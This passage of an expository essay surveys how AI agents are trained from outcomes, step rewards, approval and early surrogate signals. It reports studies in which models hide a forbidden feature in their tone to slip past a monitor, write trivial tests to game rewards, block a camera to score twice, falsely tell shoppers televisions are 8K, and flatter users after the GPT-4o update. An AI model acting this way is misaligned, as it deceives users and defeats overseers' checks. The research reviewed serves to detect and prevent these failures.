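Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for process feedback on harder problems. The researchers, at OpenAI, had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions and used the labels to train a reward model, which then chose among many attempts at each problem. Its choices were right on 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, they were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

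The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions, and process feedback still performed better. Part of its lead over checking final answers arose because that check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The researchers did not train the problem-solving model on the reward models' scores, so their result concerns choosing between finished attempts.

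Human labels for steps are expensive, and later methods often replaced them. These methods estimate the quality of a step from the results of sampled continuations (*LeanPRM*, 2026), so the feedback on steps still comes from outcomes. If the model reaches the right answer in six of eight attempts continuing from step 5, but in only two of eight from step 6, then step 6 was probably a mistake.

This is harder with agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a single action is less clearly right or wrong than a line of mathematics. Sampling continuations also requires restoring the environment to its earlier state, which may not be possible with a website or a customer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that a log alone may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent restarts a server before an update exactly when the server has a hidden fault,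 and every update succeeds. The faulty servers may have needed the restart, or they may have been fine without it and a restart would have broken the healthy ones. Both possibilities produce the same log. Finding out which is true would require restoring a server to its earlier state and trying both actions.

### What can be learned from one score per run

Chatterji and colleagues studied a learner that hears only "success" or "failure" at the end of each run. They assumed that the chance of success depends on a weighted sum of known features of the run:

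P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d)])

The φs are the features, and the ws are the weights the learner has to discover. With a suitable method, the learner's total shortfall, meaning the number of successes it misses compared with the best possible behaviour, provably grows only with the square root of the number of runs. After four times as many runs, the total shortfall has at most doubled, so the average shortfall per run has at least halved.

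A feature can describe the whole run, such as whether the delivered product matched the promised one. If someone includes that feature in the list, this learner could learn to keep promises, which a step-by-step reward cannot express without memory of earlier steps. The guarantee weakens as runs get longer and as the number of possible states grows, and the general version of the method may need an impractical amount of computation.

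Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much is lost when recorded runs have one total score each instead of a score for every step. Their method finds the step scores whose sums best fit the recorded totals, then trains on them as if they were observed scores. This might seem prone to serious error, because overrating one step and underrating another by the same amount leaves the total unchanged.

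Runs that cross at the same point largely prevent this. Suppose delivery vans reach a bridge by route A or B and leave it by route C or D, with these total scores:

| | Then C | Then D |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 9 | 7 |
| B first | 6 | 4 |

A beats B by three points whichever route follows, and C beats D by two. These differences can be found without scoring the halves separately. The promise and the delivery have no such fixed differences because the value of a promise depends on what the system delivers, so no scores for single steps fit the totals.

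Jia and colleagues proved that, apart from a constant factor, the error in predicting the average score of a new way of behaving is at most

H^1.5 × √(C × ln(M/δ) / n)

with probability 1 − δ. Here H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of recorded runs and M is the number of reward functions under consideration. C measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which the new behaviour takes any action in any state more often than the recorded runs do.

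Jia and colleagues conclude that totals are nearly as informative as step scores, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", if four conditions hold. The total must be a sum of rewards for steps. The state must contain everything from the past that matters for what comes next. The recorded runs must cover the actions that the new behaviour takes. The true reward function must be among those under consideration. The polynomial factors can be large. Keeping the bound the same when runs become ten times as long requires a thousand times as many runs, though the bound is a worst case.

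For language-model agents, the conditions on memory and coverage conflict. Suppose the agent in the recorded runs chooses between two commands at random at each of 20 steps. If the state is only the step number, each command appears in half the runs at every step, and C is at most 2. If the state is the full history, each sequence of 20 commands appears in about one run in a million, and C can reach about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that treat all the text so far as the state. A state that records the promise and omits the routine steps would avoid the problem, but the designer would have to know that the promise mattered.

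Jia and colleagues also examined which estimates from sampled continuations can safely serve as step rewards. Suppose an agent can repair a program with a patch, which works 90% of the time, or by rewriting it. A rewrite always works with the right one of two libraries and never with the other, and the agent currently picks between them at random. If the reward for each step is the chance of success after it, the patch gets 0.9 for the decision and 0.9 for carrying it out, or 1.8 in total. A rewrite with the right library gets 0.5 and then 1, or 1.5, although it is the better plan. If the reward is instead the *change* in the chance of success, and the agent initially chooses each plan half the time, the patch totals 0.2 and the rewrite 0.3. They proved that rewarding these changes (advantages) always favours the best behaviour if the estimates are exact, while rewarding the chances themselves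 can favour a worse one.

Totals can be much less useful when the agent has to discover good behaviour by trial and error. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that learns efficiently from totals in many environments. But it also constructs a problem with only two steps where the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities. With a score for each step, the number of runs grows roughly with the square of that number.

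### Finding the steps that mattered

Many recent methods try to estimate how much each step contributed to the outcome without asking anyone to label the steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* counted 56 such methods published for language models between January 2024 and July 2026.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) compares actions that different runs took in the same state. Suppose four of eight runs reach a kitchen with a cold mug in hand. Two go to the microwave and eventually succeed, and two go to the cabinet and fail. The comparison credits the walk to the microwave, whatever else happened in those runs. *State2State* (2026) describes the formula:

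credit for a step = advantage of the run + ω × advantage of the step among actions in the same state

The number ω sets the weight of the local comparison. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 90.8% of tasks in the simulated household ALFWorld and, in one version, 75.2% in the simulated shop WebShop.

The local comparison is unreliable when few runs share a state, as *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out. If only two runs reach the kitchen and one fails much later for an unrelated reason, the failure counts against what that run did in the kitchen. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore varies the mix of run credit and step credit with each decision, depending on how improbable the agent's response was. It reports the highest average success rates of the methods it compared in both environments.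 But these tasks are short. In the tests for *GAGPO* (2026), runs ended after at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. Two runs of a large software project are unlikely ever to pass through exactly the same state.

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, needed only similar actions, not identical states. Their agents answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. When an agent's context fills up, it writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that contained critical evidence. The training software then compares the citations across runs of the same question, treating two searches as the same if they found largely the same documents:

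- If at least two successful runs cite a search and no failed run does, it gets extra credit.
- If at least two failed runs cite it and no successful run does, it can get an extra penalty.
- If both kinds of run cite it, it gets the ordinary credit for the run.

The comparison stops an agent from earning credit by citing everything. On the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, this method beat the next-best training method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had only 83 questions, so these leads are about seven and five questions. On two other sets of research questions, the lead was nearly five points.

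Yin and colleagues assume that each turn contributes independently to the result. This assumption is reasonable for searches that each find one fact, but it fails for a promise and its delivery, because neither step is good or bad without the other. Successful and failed runs would contain the same promises equally often.

### When a good outcome misleads

Better credit assignment does not help if the outcome itself is misleading, and a single success may be luck. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* tested a small agent eight times on each task. The agent solved 29 tasks at least once, but only six every time and 12 only once or twice. Those 12 tasks accounted for between 11% and 22% of all its successes. Someone who ran each task once would see about 14 successes and could not tell the dependable ones from the lucky ones. Running a task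 many times solves this problem where that is practical, but a company can carry out a five-year plan only once.

A bad procedure can also produce a good result. Mohammadi's support agent, for example, could skip an eligibility check and still send the right reply. Training on outcomes can encourage such procedures, as *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed with simulated loan applications. A language model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

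After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, but the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with doubt, then rejected the English teacher. The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide this, because the model still encoded nationality in the tone in one experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it instead of penalising them.

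The best reply is to have the outcome check measure the procedure as well. Farquhar and colleagues exposed the hidden rule by changing only the nationality and seeing whether the decision changed. An evaluator can run the same test for any forbidden influence that someone has thought of.

Sometimes an automatic check covers only part of what people want. METR asked four active maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 patches written by AI models, most of which had passed the automatic tests of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure to correct for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted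 would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than on the tests. Some patches did not properly fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Patches that work but have these style problems make the codebase slightly harder to maintain, which the tests for a single bug do not measure.

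METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt each, while a human programmer would revise a patch after the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. A developer can have people review a sample of the work that passes the tests. If they reject half of it, the developer knows roughly how far to discount the score and what to add to the tests.

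Discounting stops working if the system learns to satisfy the check, because the gap then grows during training. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned points for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as several with the same answer, and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured score rose while its score on a separate set of good tests stayed low.

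Those separate tests are the best answer to this problem because the model could not see or influence them. METR's reviewers similarly had to check for cheating behind high scores in its time-horizon tests. But if developers use a hidden check as a training reward for long, the system will learn to satisfy that check too, and they can correct the reward only for problems that someone discovers.

### Rewarding approval instead of results

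Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a method that does not depend on noticing the cheating. They call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose actions for the sum of all the rewards that follow. MONA rewards each action only with

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value the overseer recognises.

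Suppose the programming model can write trivial or thorough tests, and both earn 0.9 for correctness. Its code then passes all the trivial tests, earning 1, but only 60% of the thorough ones, earning 0.6. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the totals are 1.9 for trivial tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so training favours trivial tests. MONA leaves out the later reward, so both choices score 0.9 and the model gains nothing by making its later work easier. Even slight approval for thoroughness would then make thorough tests score higher.

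In the experiment, the model trained with MONA had a lower measured score than the other model but did better on the separate tests, although both received the same feedback on each step. In the loan experiment, the model trained with MONA achieved about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

MONA removes the incentive for cheating that takes two or more steps, none of which would be rewarded on its own. It does not prevent cheating in one step. The programming model could still read its tests and write code that returns each expected answer, and an assistant could still flatter a user in a single reply. The agent still has a reason to make an action look better to the overseer than it is.

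MONA gives up good strategies that people fail to recognise. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, that experts at first took for a blunder. Ordinary reinforcement learning could find this move, known as "Move 37", because winning at Go is exactly defined. An overseer who rated moves in advance would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training. In January 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the time, but presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

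Farquhar and colleagues tried to get better approval in the loan task by sampling continuations, as other methods do to label steps. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the rewritten text. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. Showing overseers what followed would better inform their judgements, but it would also reward any trick that improved the result.

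MONA therefore needs overseers who can judge a step from the prefix view, which led Liu and colleagues' judge to undervalue opening the microwave. Overseers can have much more information than that judge had. They can read everything up to the step, ask the agent to explain it, consult experts or spend weeks on one decision, since training does not have to happen in real time. One risk is that the agent may learn to write persuasive explanations. An overseer who sees only a short excerpt lacks the earlier record and could approve deletions that an inbox's owner had forbidden.

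Approval does not have to be perfect to be useful, as Farquhar and colleagues found in a small grid world where the agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. With accurate approval, an agent that considered only the next reward pushed in one box, as intended, while agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. With errors added to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task at all. Even when the errors were large, there was a planning distance at which the agent completed the task without blocking the camera.

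The researchers could see where that range lay in the grid world because they knew what the trick was. For real work, they advise designers to make each step as large as overseers can accurately evaluate. This can work for a set of tests, which an expert can read in full. Choosing the database for a software project is also a single step, but an overseer who approves the choice is predicting how the database will perform months later, and MONA would train the agent on that prediction whether or not it was right.

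## Early signs as stand-ins for late results

Waiting a few months would show whether the overseer was right about the database, but by then the developer may have trained several newer models. When an outcome comes too late to be useful, people often rely on a *surrogate*, an early measurement used in its place. Doctors do this when they treat a fall in blood pressure as evidence that a drug will prevent strokes.

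A surrogate has to predict how the result it replaces will change when somebody changes the treatment, the teaching or the AI model, but it does not have to resemble that result.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that an early sign should meet before it replaces a late result. Let A record whether a person received the change under test, S the early sign and Y the late result. The condition is

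P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

Among people with the same early sign, the late result must be equally likely to be good with or without the change. If two patients have the same blood pressure, their risk of stroke should not depend on whether one of them reached it by taking the drug. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives a version of this condition that compares people who also share a known background, such as age.

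*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways the condition can fail. The change may affect the result other than through the sign, as when a drug lowers blood pressure but also damages the heart. Or something unmeasured may influence both the sign and the result. For example, keen students may practise more and also pass more exams because they are keen. If a school pays everyone to practise, students will practise more but will not become keener. A forecast based on the past relationship between practice and exam results will then be too optimistic, even if practice does some good.

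A correlation between the sign and the result is therefore not enough.

### A better sign and a worse result

Suppose a software company has an assistant that helps customers fix faults. The result it cares about is whether the fault is still fixed a month later. The early sign is whether the customer clicks thumbs-up after the conversation. The company gives 1,000 customers the old assistant and another 1,000 a new, more reassuring one:

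| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who clicked thumbs-up | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, fixed after a month | 400 (80%) | 455 (65%) |
| Customers who did not click | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, fixed after a month | 200 (40%) | 90 (30%) |
| All faults fixed after a month | 600 | 545 |

With either assistant, customers who click thumbs-up are about twice as likely to have a lasting repair as those who don't, and the new assistant gets more clicks. If the company applied the old assistant's success rates to the new assistant's click counts, it would expect 700 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.4 = 680 lasting repairs. It actually gets 545, fewer than with the old assistant.

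Prentice's condition fails here because a thumbs-up is followed by a lasting repair 80% of the time with the old assistant and 65% with the new one. Perhaps the reassurance persuades some customers to click before they have checked the repair. Statisticians call this reversal the *surrogate paradox*. The company cannot detect it from clicks alone, so it has to follow at least some customers for the full month.

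### Combining several signs

The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues proposed combining several early signs into a *surrogate index*, which is a prediction of the late result. The method needs past records that contain both the signs and the result, and a new experiment in which only the signs are available yet:

1. Use the past records to estimate the average result for each combination of signs S and background facts X. This is the index, μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].
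2. Calculate the index for each person in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of the people without the change from the average index of those with it.

Suppose the software company also records whether each customer comes back with the same fault within a week:

| Early signs | Fixed after a month, in past records | Share of customers, old assistant | Share of customers, new assistant |
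|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, did not come back | 90% | 40% | 35% |
| Thumbs-up, came back | 40% | 10% | 35% |
| No thumbs-up, did not come back | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| No thumbs-up, came back | 20% | 10% | 18% |

Weighting the success rates by these shares gives an index of 60% for the old assistant and 54.5% for the new one, which matches what happened. The forecast from thumbs-up alone was 68%. The second sign corrects the error because, in this invented case, every failure that the reassurance hides brings the customer back within the week.

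*The Proximal Surrogate Index* sets out the method's three assumptions. First, after accounting for known background facts, who received the change must be unrelated to how they would have done anyway, which random assignment ensures. Second, the signs together must meet Prentice's condition. Third, the signs must predict the result in the new experiment just as they did in the past records, which is called *comparability*.

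Adding more early signs makes it more plausible that the whole effect of the change passes through them, but it does not remove unmeasured causes. Comparability is a particular worry with AI systems because the past records come from older models, and a new model may earn a thumbs-up in a way that no older model did.

Researchers can check an index once the late results arrive. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared an index based on 14 days of data with the effects measured at 63 days, using 200 Netflix experiments that tested 1,098 variations of the service. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, the index identified only 65% to 79% of the variations that were clearly beneficial at 63 days. High overall agreement is easy to reach if most variations make no detectable difference. If 5%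 did, a forecaster who always answered "no difference" would also be right 95% of the time.

The Netflix index was also an easy case, since it used early readings of a measurement to predict the same measurement only seven weeks ahead. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) looked further ahead, at revenue over 18 months. From the second month onwards, its index gave estimates that the researchers could not distinguish from those based on the actual 18-month revenue. The way the early figures were combined mattered a good deal, because when the researchers chose which customers to target directly from revenue in the first one to six months, the resulting policy did not detectably beat the existing one.

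People may call an estimate a "surrogate index" without having examined these assumptions. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, reports that practitioners also use the term loosely for any short-run effect that they interpret as an estimate of the long-run one, sometimes after multiplying it by a conversion factor.

### Half a minute of teaching

The best evidence for short observation comes from research on brief clips of human behaviour. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results in which people watched less than five minutes of behaviour and predicted some outcome in social or clinical psychology. The overall correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.39. If both follow a bell curve, about 63% of the people observers rate above average will turn out above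 average, compared with 50% by chance.

Predictions from clips of less than half a minute did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions based on four or five minutes. A later study of specific behaviours, *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions*, found that one-minute slices lost some predictive power compared with the full five minutes.

In the best-known example, *Half a Minute* (1993), Ambady and Rosenthal had strangers rate college teachers' nonverbal behaviour from about 30 seconds of video, then compared the ratings with evaluations by the teachers' own students. The overall correlation was 0.76. It was 0.84 for how optimistic a teacher seemed, 0.82 for how confident, and 0.32 for how honest, which was not statistically significant. Because there were only 13 teachers, the 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation is wide,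 from about 0.36 to 0.92.

Half a minute of teaching can be enough to predict students' evaluations because a teacher's manner recurs in every lesson. Like a clerk's rudeness, it is an average over many short stretches, and the students who fill in the evaluations have watched it all term.

### Well-rated teachers and later courses

Colleges often use student evaluations to decide which teachers to promote, treating them as an early sign of how much students have learned. This assumption is hard to test because students normally choose their teachers. If able students choose demanding professors, those students will do well later regardless of how well they are taught.

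*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which had assigned them at random to professors in its required courses. In introductory calculus, every class had the same syllabus and exams, and each professor marked one exam question for all students. Students then had to take further courses that built on calculus, even if they had done badly in the first.

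Carrell and West estimated how much each of 91 calculus professors improved results in the calculus course and in later courses, then compared both estimates with the professors' student evaluations. On all six evaluation questions they report, better-rated professors improved results more in the calculus course and less in the later ones. An extra point for "effectiveness in facilitating my learning" was associated with results 0.54 standard deviations higher, relative to other professors, in the calculus course and 0.45 lower in the later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best evaluations.

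Students of professors with more than three years' experience showed the opposite pattern, doing worse in calculus and better later. Carrell and West can only speculate about why. All the professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have stuck to what it tested while more experienced ones taught a broader understanding. Students who did badly in calculus may also have worked harder afterwards to make up for it.

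The reversal is less certain than these figures suggest. When Carrell and West ranked the professors by both kinds of result, the correlation was −0.68. But the variances and covariance in their model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the covariance was not statistically significant. Three of the six negative links between evaluations and later results were significant at the usual 5% level, and the other three only at 10%. An earlier version of the paper, which drew its conclusion about evaluations from all subjects, more mildly called evaluations "poor predictors" of later achievement. The effects on students were also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average at preparing students for later courses raised their later results by 0.05 standard deviations, so an extra point on the evaluation goes with a loss of about 0.02.

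It is safer to conclude that evaluations are a bad guide to later learning than that popular teachers do harm. Either conclusion is compatible with the research on clips, because Ambady and Rosenthal predicted what students would think of a teacher, while Carrell and West examined how well students did in the next course.

The two correlations also cannot be combined to work out how closely ratings of clips track later results. Suppose that, for the same teachers, ratings of clips correlated at 0.76 with evaluations, and evaluations correlated at −0.31 with later results, as in Carrell and West's rankings. The correlation between the ratings of clips and later results could then be anything from −0.85 to 0.38. Somebody would have to compare the two directly to find out.

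### The GPT-4o update

AI companies collect ratings similar to teaching evaluations. ChatGPT users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, usually before they have acted on it.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic in ways that went beyond flattery. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

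The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward in training. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer more agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

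Before release, automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signs from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI had just used in training. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well in this kind of trial whether or not its advice is any better. Clicks may have been a fair sign of quality for older models, but training on them changed what a click meant, so the new model's clicks could no longer be compared with the earlier ones.

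OpenAI did not publish the size of each change's effect, so readers cannot tell how much of the problem came from the clicks. Flattery is also often visible in a single reply, and the expert testers had noticed something without waiting for any consequences. It takes longer to learn whether a person who received encouragement instead of advice went on to make a bad decision.

OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help when users discover that the advice they received was bad. But some users never will, because people who follow bad advice seldom learn what better advice would have achieved.

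### Ratings after simulated consequences

Developers could wait for the real consequences of advice before asking for a rating, but this takes time, and letting people suffer from bad advice to collect ratings would be unethical. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model simulate the consequences instead.

In their main test, a chatbot advises shoppers. It can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. One shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three has. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and it learned to claim that two of the televisions were 8K. Another version, trained on ratings given after a simulated purchase, when the shopper had found out whether the television was suitable, said that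 none of them was 8K.

Another language model played the shoppers and gave all the ratings used in training. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the shoppers' decisions fell. The researchers then tested chatbots trained in both ways on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
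|---|---|---|
| Rating before the consequences (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the consequences (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The real value is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. A more expensive suitable product scores less than 1. On average, then, people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have done better to buy nothing. The ratings people gave before they learned this, 3.74 and 3.69, were far too close to tell the two chatbots apart.

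People who gave higher immediate ratings to the honest chatbot, which was trained with hindsight, had tended to make better decisions, but the researchers found no significant relationship between ratings and decisions for the dishonest chatbot. A company that used the honest chatbot's records to learn how ratings predict good purchases would therefore misjudge the dishonest one.

Simulated consequences did not help in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, because the trained model's text could influence the simulated decision. Liang and colleagues keep the simulated outcome separate from what the chatbot says. The chatbot can talk a shopper into buying a television, but its claims do not change the screen resolution the shopper finds at home. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because the chatbot cannot gain by distorting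 the simulation.

A simulation can easily show whether a television has 8K resolution because the product's description states the resolution, but nobody has a comparable description of how a codebase will hold up over two years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated step may be too simple for decisions with several stages. A plausible simulation that leaves out the late consequence would teach the model to ignore it.

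### Practice with an AI tutor

A student's score on practice problems is an early sign of how they will do in the exam. An AI tutor can raise the practice score by supplying the answers, without teaching anything. Two students with the same practice score then have different exam prospects if only one had the tutor's help, which breaks Prentice's condition.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies with strong causal evidence. Students did significantly better on maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI tools, but the effects were mixed when researchers tested them without the tools. Tools that guided students step by step looked more promising than general-purpose ones that simply gave answers. By November, an update to the review drew on 52 studies but still warned against generalising broadly to American schools.

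Three randomised trials reported in 2026 measured the effects of weeks or months of use, with very different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the most favourable result, from Sierra Leone. Teachers were asked to use the Gemini model's guided learning feature in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. Among 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, the feature raised maths results by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

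The gains were smaller in Tennessee, where Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools over two years for *One Click Away*. Students in remedial maths sessions used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coached them instead of giving answers. Their results rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy alone. An early count of users would have looked excellent, because 96% of students tried the tutor at least once. But the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Many messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt.

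The third trial found harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which of 30 instructors at a large American university would get a tutor for their courses. The courses had 2,379 students in all, and the tutor used GPT-4o and drew on the instructors' own materials. In comparisons between classes of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the middle to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support.

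Earlier studies had led researchers to expect better work during the course and worse results once the help was gone. In this trial, the effect on homework scores was zero or negative, so even the early work did not improve. Participation in online course activities, such as discussions, assignments and quizzes, was a clearer early warning, falling by 0.90 standard deviations. Some of these activities may count towards the final grade, so part of the fall in grades could reflect missed work rather than weaker understanding. About 74% of students' requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or test preparation.

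The trials show that access and use are poor stand-ins for learning. They differ in the students' age, the tutor and the role of the teacher, so they cannot show which of these caused the difference in results. A school that wants an early sign of learning could give students a short test without the tutor after a few weeks, so that the score at least excludes the tutor's direct help.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

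Early signs can also exaggerate a late result. If one chatbot reply shifts a person's opinion slightly, multiplying that shift by the number of replies in a year could overstate the total change. Li, Jiang and Liu imagine a user whose assistant keeps confirming that other people cannot be trusted. The example is worrying because the effect might build up with each reply, but it might also fade between conversations, or the user might hear other views.

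Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested gradual persuasion directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

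Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much, or 21 points on the yes-or-no question.

Large effects from single conversations are not unusual. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a charity. But experiments like these assign people to conversations meant to persuade them. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force its users into such conversations, so the experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. A judge who read only a transcript of one such conversation would learn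 how persuasive the model can be, but not how often users would start one.

The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, which may have been rare for many users. The open conversation also came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect may have had less time to fade. And because people also hear about economic policy from the news and from friends, their opinions on it may be harder to shift gradually than a lonely user's trust in other people. The experiment is still strong evidence against assuming that small effects add up. Testing whether they do in another setting would also require following users there for weeks.
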